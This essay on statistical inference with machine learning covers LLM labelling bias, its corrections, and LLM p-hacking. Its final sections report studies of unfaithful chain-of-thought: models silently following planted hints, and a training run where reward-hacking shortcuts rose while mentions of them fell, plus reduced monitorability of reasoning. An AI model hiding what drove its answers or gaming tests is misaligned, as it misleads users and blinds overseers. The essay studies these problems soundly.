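Every term in the numerator multiplies one error by another. If both errors are about 0.1 on a standardised scale, their product is only about 0.01. If the models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error as n grows. With a single model for the outcome and no correction, the model's error would enter the estimate directly.

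Nobody can fully verify this accuracy condition because the true m and ℓ are unknown. A referee can still ask how well each model predicts held-out data and whether other algorithms lead to a similar slope. The method also needs some variation in the reward that the other features do not predict. If they predict the reward almost perfectly, its residuals are tiny and the standard error becomes very large.

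When the effect differs between cases, the slope gives more weight to those whose treatment is hard to predict. For a yes-or-no treatment such as finishing college, researchers often prefer an estimator that averages the following score over everyone:

f₁ − f₀ + T(Y − f₁)/p − (1 − T)(Y − f₀)/(1 − p)

Here f₁ and f₀ are a person's predicted earnings with and without a degree, p is the predicted probability of finishing college, and T is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. For a graduate with predictions of 50 and 42, actual earnings of 54 and a probability of 0.5, the score is (50 − 42) + (54 − 50)/0.5 = 16. In a large sample, the average score is right if either the earnings model or the probability model is right. The researcher again uses cross-fitting and calculates a standard error from the spread of the scores.

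Other methods look for groups that a treatment affects differently. Lundberg and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Brand and colleagues that used causal trees, which split the population wherever the estimated effect changes most. In that study, finishing college reduced low-wage work most among people from disadvantaged backgrounds, including those whose mothers had not finished high school.

### Why inspecting the models cannot rule out confounding

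All these estimates assume that the researcher has measured every important confounder. Suppose employers with good reputations pay more and also attract workers faster, but the data do not include reputation. The researcher then can't tell whether an extra cent shortens a task's time on the website by 0.5 hours, or by only 0.2 hours, with the better reputation of higher-paying employers accounting for the other 0.3.

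Both situations could produce the same table of rewards, hours and features. Training on that table would then produce the same two models, with identical weights, in either situation. Even someone who understood every weight could not tell which situation had produced the data. The evidence would have to come from outside the models, for example from knowledge of how employers set rewards or from an experiment that assigned rewards at random. Lundberg and colleagues call such assumptions untestable and write that machine learning does not help with them.

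### Changed conditions, missing outcomes and rare cases

None of these methods protects a researcher who applies her conclusion to conditions unlike those in her data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conformal prediction for chronic kidney disease. The models were meant to achieve 90 per cent coverage but achieved only 22 to 25 per cent on a different population of patients. A drop this large is a clear warning, but doctors can detect it only once they have the correct diagnoses for some of the new patients. The effect of a higher reward could similarly change if different people joined Mechanical Turk, and its original standard error would not reflect the change.

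Missing outcomes cause a related difficulty. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) applies conformal methods to experiments in which some participants drop out. The basic guarantee would cover the dropouts only if they were exchangeable with the people who stayed. If people left because the treatment was making them unhappy, intervals based on those who stayed could be badly wrong, and the data needed to detect the error would be missing. Half of the outcomes needed to calculate a causal effect are always missing, because we cannot observe, for example, the same person both with and without a college degree.

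Even researchers who do everything correctly have little evidence about rare events. One of the civil war papers without leakage tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. It reported an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than the models the paper claimed it beat. Conformal intervals for a rare group are very wide when the researcher calibrates them separately. Without separate calibration, they may miss the true value too often in that group without the researcher noticing. In double machine learning, if almost nobody with certain features receives a treatment, there are few treated cases to compare with untreated ones.

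### Where an explanation adds information

LIME exposed a model's reliance on message headers that a held-out test could not detect, and a feature ranking can do the same for some leakage. In the blood pressure study, a ranking would probably have put the patients' medication near the top, where a doctor could recognise the mistake. Rankings are less useful against other forms of leakage. If a researcher has filled in missing values incorrectly, the top features may still be reasonable ones, such as national income, and only the code will show the error.

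Explanations may also help to predict which models will fail when conditions change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1 per cent in some tasks and by more than 70 per cent in others. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight but gave almost no indication of which would fail badly. The paper proposes the top feature's share of total SHAP importance as a warning sign, because a model that depends heavily on one feature is vulnerable if that feature's relationship with the outcome changes. Eight tasks from one crisis are not enough to establish a general rule, but a researcher can calculate this share without waiting for the new outcomes needed to measure coverage.

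## Language models that label text for statistical analysis

A political scientist might have a language model label 50,000 speeches as populist or not, then run a regression on the labels as if they were data. She could have people check a few hundred of them.

Many researchers skip that check. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested language models as labellers in social science or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 ignored validation.

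### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose half the speeches come from party A and half from party B, and 20 per cent of each party's speeches are populist. The model finds all of party A's populist speeches but also labels a tenth of the party's other speeches populist, so party A's share comes out at 28 per cent. It labels none of party B's other speeches populist but misses a fifth of the populist ones, so party B's share comes out at 16 per cent. The model labels 94 per cent of all the speeches correctly, but a regression using its labels shows a gap of 12 percentage points, plus or minus 0.7, when the true gap is zero.

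If the error is the model's label minus the correct one, then

estimated difference = true difference + (average error in A − average error in B)

Here the average errors of +8 and −4 points produce the gap of 12 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that errors can cancel overall and still distort a comparison. A model that overstates populism by 5 points in one party and understates it by 5 in the other gets the total share right but the difference wrong by 10 points.

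Random errors shrink real differences. If a model flips 15 per cent of labels at random, a true share p becomes 0.15 + 0.7p, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 7. Errors related to the variables in the regression are more dangerous because they can push the estimate in either direction.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulation. They created 10,000 artificial medical records in which a new drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0, and used three artificial labellers to label whether each record mentioned the side effect.

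| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Of the three labellers, the least accurate one produced the best estimate of the drug's risk. A researcher choosing by accuracy would have picked one of the other two. One of those made the drug look safer than it is, and the other made it look more dangerous.

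Yang and Wang then found the same problem in real data. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on the children's writing about social studies. Scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) produced a modest effect, while the one with the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65. In a study of Russian state television, human labels had shown that coverage tended to credit officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, while labels from others suggested that coverage tended to blame officials for bad news.

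### The LLM hacking study

Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including identifying the political ideology of manifestos, the stance of tweets and the politeness of online comments. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the texts with five to seven differently worded prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

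The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and one on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A false positive is a difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level with the model's labels but not with the human ones. A missed effect is the reverse, and a wrong sign means that both differences are significant but point in opposite directions. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with an effect in the human labels and those without one.

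| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Random labels rarely produce a false positive because they are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's false positive rate of 26 per cent therefore suggests that many of its errors differed systematically between groups. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect with the right sign, its estimate was off by about 40 per cent on average.

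Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Higher accuracy also helped but did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 93 per cent still had a 50 per cent risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk varied widely by task, from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent for some models on ideology and factual accuracy. It did not correlate significantly with agreement among human coders, so researchers cannot assume that a task is safe because people find it easy.

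Small effects were the most vulnerable to error. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the rate of false positives approached 70 per cent. Some of these reversals are minor, since a p-value that moves from 0.06 to 0.04 counts as an error although little has changed. But errors remained common far from the threshold. The researchers could explain only 15 per cent of the variation, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of that explained portion.

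Prompt wording matters much more when a researcher wants a particular answer. For 94 per cent of hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Where there was an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68 per cent. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the rate of false effects to about 70 per cent and the rate of hidden effects to about 68 per cent. Readers who see only the chosen combination cannot tell whether it was chosen for its result.

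The study treats human labels as correct and leaves out texts on which the coders disagreed, so its rates could be higher or lower than those in ordinary research. Its models date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a researcher would still have to measure how those mistakes relate to her variables.

### Prediction-powered inference

She can do this by having people label a random sample of the texts and using the sample to correct the model's labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate a valid confidence interval for the corrected result, whatever model produced the labels. For a share or an average, the estimate is

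θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

The first term is the average of the model's labels f on N texts without human labels. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the model's average error on n texts that have a human label y. The model's bias appears in both terms and cancels out. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

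Suppose the model marks 40 per cent of 10,000 speeches as populist. People also label 500 other speeches, drawn at random from the same archive. Among these, the model marks 41 per cent as populist and the coders 35 per cent. The model has wrongly marked 9 per cent of the 500 and missed 3 per cent, so it overstates the share by 6 points:

θ̂ = 40 − (41 − 35) = 34 per cent

The interval has to allow for chance in both terms:

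θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

An error is +1 for a speech the model wrongly marked, −1 for one it missed and 0 for the rest. The average squared error is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12, and subtracting the square of the average error gives a variance of 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The variance of the model's labels is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.1164/500 + 0.24/10,000) = 0.031

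or about 3 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 40% | 39% to 41% |
| Hand labels alone | 35% | 31% to 39% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 34% | 31% to 37% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number, and labelling more speeches with the same model would narrow it without correcting its centre. The corrected interval is narrower than the one from hand labels because the model's errors have a lower variance (0.1164) than the human labels (0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275). To match the corrected interval's precision by hand alone, the coders would have to read about 890 speeches instead of 500.

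A comparison between parties needs a separate correction for each party, not just a correction to the overall share. In the earlier example, the researcher would have to subtract 8 points from party A and add 4 to party B, so she needs enough hand labels from each party to estimate its correction. For regressions, Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same idea to the equations that determine the coefficients.

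If the model is poor, the basic method can give a less precise estimate than hand labels alone. When false positives and false negatives balance, the variance of the errors equals the share of texts on which the model and the coders disagree. In the example, using the model's labels would reduce precision if the two disagreed on more than about 22 per cent of speeches. For a category that covers only 5 per cent of texts, the limit is about 5 per cent. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a weight λ, estimated from the hand-labelled sample. A weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 34.3 per cent, plus or minus 2.8.

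### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar correction for social scientists who run regressions on labelled texts. In one of its simulations, uncorrected labels that were 90 per cent accurate produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40 per cent of the time.

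Their method, design-based supervised learning, first trains another model, ĝ, on the hand-labelled texts. It predicts the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the text, such as its author's party. Each text then receives a corrected label:

ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(y − ĝ)

where R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the researcher selected it for hand-labelling. The researcher trains ĝ by cross-fitting, as in double machine learning, and then uses ỹ as the outcome in her regression.

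Suppose she selects one speech in twenty, so π is 0.05, and ĝ gives a certain group of speeches a 0.8 probability of being populist. An unread speech in the group keeps the value 0.8. A speech that the coders mark as populist gets 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8, and one that they reject gets 0.8 − 0.8/0.05 = −15.2. These numbers make no sense as labels for single speeches, but their average is right. If only 60 per cent of the group is really populist, the expected average is

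0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × −15.2) = 0.6

even though ĝ predicted 0.8. The result would be correct for any other prediction too. Unlike the probability of treatment in double machine learning, the selection probability is known, because the researcher set it herself. A bad prediction therefore widens the interval without biasing a large-sample estimate.

If every text has the same chance of selection and the language model's own label serves as ĝ, the average of the corrected labels is essentially the prediction-powered estimate. Design-based supervised learning can also learn from other features, and it lets researchers sample some texts more heavily than others, for example to get enough speeches from a small party.

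Egami and colleagues tested it on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using labels from GPT-3, an early language model, to study which legislators propose bills about the economy. Their intervals had the right coverage, and in a sample with equal numbers of economic and other bills, the typical error was 14 per cent lower than with hand labels alone. It was 31 per cent lower when the prompt included five examples. They also estimated how common various categories were in 17 other datasets, using 100 hand labels for each dataset. For misinformation, where the language model was 78 per cent accurate, the correction cut the typical error from 5.0 points with hand labels alone to 4.3. For toxic language, where it was 57 per cent accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9.

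*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two corrections on four datasets. Both had lower errors on average than hand labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference. But on a dataset of misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and hand labels alone, and the researchers could not determine why.

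Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions instead of measuring the size of errors, and their results were less favourable. Adding 100 hand labels to a model's labels without correction left the false positive rate at 30 per cent or more. Using the hand labels alone lowered the rate to about 10 per cent, and the corrections also reduced it sharply. But the corrected analyses missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mixtures, by up to 60 percentage points, because valid confidence intervals are wider. On average, using 1,000 hand labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20 per cent.

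The datasets probably account for part of this disagreement. None had more than 10,000 texts in the experiment, many had fewer than 2,000, and the hand labels covered up to 70 per cent of a dataset. When people have already read most of the texts, a model's labels add little information. A researcher with 50,000 speeches and 500 hand labels has more to gain from a correction.

### When the corrections fail

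Both methods depend on how the researcher chose the texts for hand-labelling. If she took all 500 speeches from the latest parliament, she would measure the model's error on recent speeches and apply it to older ones, where the error might be different. Design-based supervised learning allows some texts to have a higher chance of selection than others, but she must know every text's chance, and none can be zero. If she labels only the speeches on which two models disagree, the sample will leave out every speech that both models mislabel in the same way.

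A larger sample does not solve the problem of unreliable human coders. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated studies of 50,000 texts in which two coders read a tenth of the texts and sometimes made mistakes. The standard correction, applied to the coders' combined label, gave estimates far below the true coefficient of 1, and its 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value. Combining the labels did not help because both coders tended to mislabel the same difficult texts.

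In a test on about 116,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, which crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks, the uncorrected coefficient was off by 0.39 and the corrected one by 0.33. Chew and Williams recommend having an expert label a random subset of the texts that the coders have read, with more of the texts on which the coders disagree but also some on which they agree. Using the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels to correct the model's, removed almost all the bias in both tests, though the result can still be no more accurate than the expert's judgment of what counts as a personal attack.

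*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect labels for each text when researchers have no trusted ones. Any such method must assume something about how the labellers' errors are related, because models that make the same mistake will agree with one another even though they are wrong.

Even correct hand labels can be too few. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that *PPI++* has to use the same small sample to estimate the share and to judge how good the model is. For normally distributed data, it beats hand labels alone only if the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones exceeds

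1/√(n − 2)

With 500 hand labels, the threshold is 0.04, far below the correlation of about 0.75 in the worked example. With 20 hand labels, it is 0.24. For yes-or-no labels, the threshold depends on the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found the corrections unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels, and dividing 500 labels among ten parties leaves only 50 for each.

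### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

The corrections do not stop a researcher from trying prompt after prompt until one gives a significant result, a form of p-hacking. The usual safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing her plan before collecting the data. This works poorly with language models because she can try every prompt on an existing model before she registers.

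In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest committing to a model that has not been released yet. The researcher develops her prompts on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a rule for which future models qualify. She runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. In their study of four companies' models, the median wait was about ten days.

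They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the right answer is none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, where the right answer is about half the time. They counted a combination as hacking a model if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53 per cent of the time. In 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets, a combination that hacked one model did not hack the next.

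They also preregistered their own experiment. Seven combinations had hacked the last model before registration, but six of them failed on the next one, Grok 4.20. That model could still be hacked. A prompt with worked examples, which had given 51 per cent on the diet task with the previous model, gave 58 per cent with Grok 4.20, but a researcher could not have known this when she registered.

The diet results are weaker evidence than they look. A model that chose at random for each of 100 pairs would reach 53 per cent about 31 per cent of the time, so about 69 per cent of such hacks would disappear on a second attempt by chance, compared with the 73 per cent observed. Thomas and colleagues report that the protection generally held at higher thresholds. The method also found real effects about as often as a repeat analysis with the same model did.

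A researcher could cheat by secretly registering many versions and reporting the one that worked, although registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making registrations public after a time. Preregistration also does not correct the model's bias. If successive models all apply the label to party A's speeches too often, the planned analysis will reproduce the error, so the researcher still needs hand labels.

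### What a model's stated reasons add

A language model can also give a reason for each label, for instance that a speech sets honest people against a corrupt elite. But the correction formulas use only the model's labels and the human ones. If two models label every speech identically and only one gives reasons, prediction-powered inference produces the same estimate and confidence interval for each model.

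Reasons may still help the researcher improve the labels, as LIME's explanations can. They may suggest, for example, that the model relies on a party's name. If she then changes the texts or the prompt, she should measure the errors on a new hand-labelled sample, because the standard interval assumes that she did not use the same sample to adjust the model.

Reasons could also make a correction more precise if they helped to predict which labels are wrong, since ĝ can use any information about a text. The nearest evidence comes from Baumann and colleagues, who used models' stated confidence in each label to choose texts for hand-labelling and found that this made little difference compared with choosing at random. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the probabilities a model assigns to the possible labels, instead of only the most likely label, can affect how precise the corrected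 estimate is. If only the most likely label is kept, a speech with a 55 per cent probability of being populist counts the same as one with 99 per cent.

The stated reason for a label may not describe how the model produced the label. Even an accurate reason would explain only that one label, while the bias in a regression depends on how the errors differ between groups. Researchers can estimate that difference by comparing the model's labels with human judgements in each group.

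## Whether a language model's stated reasoning can be relied on

Language models seem to escape the black-box problem because they can give reasons in words. A political scientist can quote and dispute a model's stated reason for marking a speech as populist, which she cannot do with the votes of 501 decision trees. Many models also write out their steps before answering. Jason Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that this greatly improves performance on complex problems, and companies have since trained "reasoning models" to do it routinely.

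A language model generates its stated reasons the same way it generates its answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the text so far through its layers and picking a likely next token. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a stated reason matches the calculations that produced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because that reasoning becomes part of the input for later tokens, but a reason written after the answer cannot.

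Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished two roles for a model's stated reasoning, as *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) explains. Sometimes the model could have reached its answer in a single forward pass, and the written steps only justify it. In other cases, the problem needs more computation than one pass allows, so the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. The two kinds of text can look identical, so researchers run experiments to tell them apart.

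### Experiments with planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions in prompts that favoured a particular answer. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote reasoning that supported the favoured answer without mentioning what in the prompt had favoured it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models. It adds that later work found cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer demonstrably relied on one.

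In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how often hints that change a reasoning model's answer appear in its written reasoning. They asked each question with and without a hint, kept the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 per cent.

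Newer results depend heavily on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that misleading hints had influenced, from twelve open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The acknowledgement appeared only in the answer in 0.5 per cent of cases, in neither place in 11.8 per cent, and in both in the remaining 32 per cent or so. A sociologist who saved the full reasoning would have found the hint acknowledged in almost nine cases out of ten, compared with about a third if only the final answers had been saved.

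Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models from six families on difficult science questions. For each model, they chose 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly, then placed a wrong answer in the text surrounding the question. They measured

Δ = share of questions on which the model silently followed the hint − share on which it chose that answer without a hint

The result ranged from 0.03 for two models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was average at mentioning them, while GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and mentioned the fewest. A researcher therefore cannot assume that if a model resists hints, its stated reasoning will mention the ones it does follow.

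Unfaithful reasoning can be hard to recognise. Dhoot and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-3, through successive stages of training. After an early stage, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint contradicted it and openly switched to the hinted answer. After a later stage, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own conclusion.

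For researchers who work with texts, the source can have a similar effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models had to relay a document's claims but changed them. GPT-4o's reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the change. In 65.1 per cent of Claude's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A political scientist summarising propaganda needs to know what the propaganda claims, so both failures would damage her data. She could catch the second by reading the reasoning, because she would see a fact-check she had not asked for.

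*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer, because any explanation leaves something out and the hint might only draw the model towards an option that it then examines properly. This defence is less convincing when the hinted answer is wrong and the model would have answered correctly without it. A researcher also needs to know about the omitted influence if it varies with something she is studying, such as a speaker's party.

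### A training run with fewer visible shortcuts

The share of influences that a model mentions can also change during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which researchers tracked shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the written reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

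If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent as the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number openly discussed would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model only by its stated reasoning would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run under different conditions, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the fall.

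### Changing the reasoning and the facts it cites

Researchers can also alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not relied on the steps. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, which suggested that the most capable models might give the least faithful reasons.

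*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned what the test measures. According to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), the 2024 paper replicated the test on three families of models and corrected for their preference for certain answer letters. After the correction, the small models looked far less unfaithful, and the score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74). A model that can solve a problem without the steps will often give the right answer even when the steps are damaged. It may also notice the damage and correct it.

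Later findings on model size are mixed. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* reports that larger models follow their written steps more. It also cites findings that larger models are no more faithful without special training, and that training method and model family are better predictors than size of whether a model acknowledges a hint. These findings can all be true, because following written steps and disclosing a hint are different properties. They give a researcher little reason to trust a model's explanations just because the model is large.

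*Position* (2026) describes a more useful test for the political scientist's own work. The researcher changes the factors listed as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. If the stated reason for labelling a speech populist was an attack on "the corrupt elite", she could remove the attack and ask again. She could also keep the attack and change only the speaker's party. If the label remains after the first change but disappears after the second, the stated reason was probably wrong.

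Even this test is indirect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that faithfulness cannot be measured perfectly without knowledge of the model's actual internal reasoning, and warns against relying on human judgements of whether an explanation seems faithful. Fluency is a poor guide to faithfulness, as it was for the prose explanations of SHAP values. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests for researchers to consult, though outside researchers have evaluated 18 of the leading models.

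### Tracing the computation inside a model

A few experiments compare a model's explanation directly with its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

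Lindsey and colleagues found two calculations running in parallel inside the network. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The researchers suggest that the model's explanation did not match its method because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and proposed that they represent numbers along a spiral and add by manipulating the spirals, which also differs from carrying.

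A single unit of a network often has many unrelated functions, which makes a computation hard to trace. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million components that often correspond to something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". For each prompt, they recorded which components were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the answer. They then removed the components with little influence, grouped similar ones, and drew the result as a diagram of the steps.

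The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested whether it also held for the original. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the components for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They tested the addition table in a similar way, using a journal citation in which the model had to add two numbers to predict the year. Replacing the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

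These experiments are better evidence about the computation than the model's own description, but they cover little of its behaviour. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even in those cases the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute model does not reproduce the original perfectly, and it leaves out how the original selects which earlier words to use. The published examples are also the successful ones. Nobody could use this method to establish why a model labelled 50,000 speeches as it did.

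Research teams have since become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to practical problems on which progress can be measured. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on detecting and investigating unwanted behaviour. Newer tools read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results in which an improved version of such a tool finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Such a tool might one day show a political scientist that a speaker's party was active in the model when it chose a label, but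 she would still have to change the party to learn whether it affected the label.

### Tasks that are too hard without written steps

The addition problem was easy enough for the model to solve in its forward passes. On harder problems, a model may need to write out intermediate results, which makes its stated reasoning more informative. Dhoot and colleagues tested this by replacing the simple hint with a rule that the model had to work out, such as a calculation whose result pointed to the wrong answer. For most models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell close to the rate expected with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but its stated reasoning almost always mentioned them.

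The experiment cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for this result. A model may have been unable to work out the hint silently, or it may have been less inclined to follow a hint once it had to reason about it openly. The models also still sometimes followed hints silently, with values of 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and 0.17 for Qwen3.5-122B, although Qwen3.5-122B received a different kind of rule.

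One model may need to write out its steps to do a task that another can do without them. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need as the difference in accuracy with and without written reasoning. On problems that required multiplying large numbers, the difference was between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8, which could solve most of the problems without writing anything down. Models often wrote out their steps even when they did not need to, which is encouraging but gives less assurance than if they had needed to.

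Models also need written steps for fewer tasks than they used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it interviewed were mainly worried that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Even if one model's reasoning is found to be informative on a task, its successor's reasoning therefore needs to be tested again.

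### A checkable argument and a true account of its origin

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a correct method, but not the one it had used. A model's written reasoning can serve as an argument for a conclusion or as a causal account of how the model reached it. A reader can check the argument without knowing where it came from, but to check the causal account, she needs evidence about the model, such as the results of changing its input or tracing its computation.

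Suppose an economist gives a language model the results of a job-training experiment. Of 400 people who received training, 120 found work, compared with 90 of the 400 who did not. The model writes that the difference is 30 − 22.5 = 7.5 percentage points and that its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7/400 + 0.225 × 0.775/400) = 0.031

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.6 points. The economist can redo the arithmetic, look up the formula, and confirm from the study's records that a lottery decided who received training. If everything is correct, the argument supports the result even if the network reached 0.031 by some strange combination of approximations.

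She can check a program the same way. If the model writes code to calculate the interval, she can run it on 1,000 simulated datasets with a known effect and count how many of the intervals contain that effect, which should be about 950. She can make and interpret this count without relying on the model's comments in the code.

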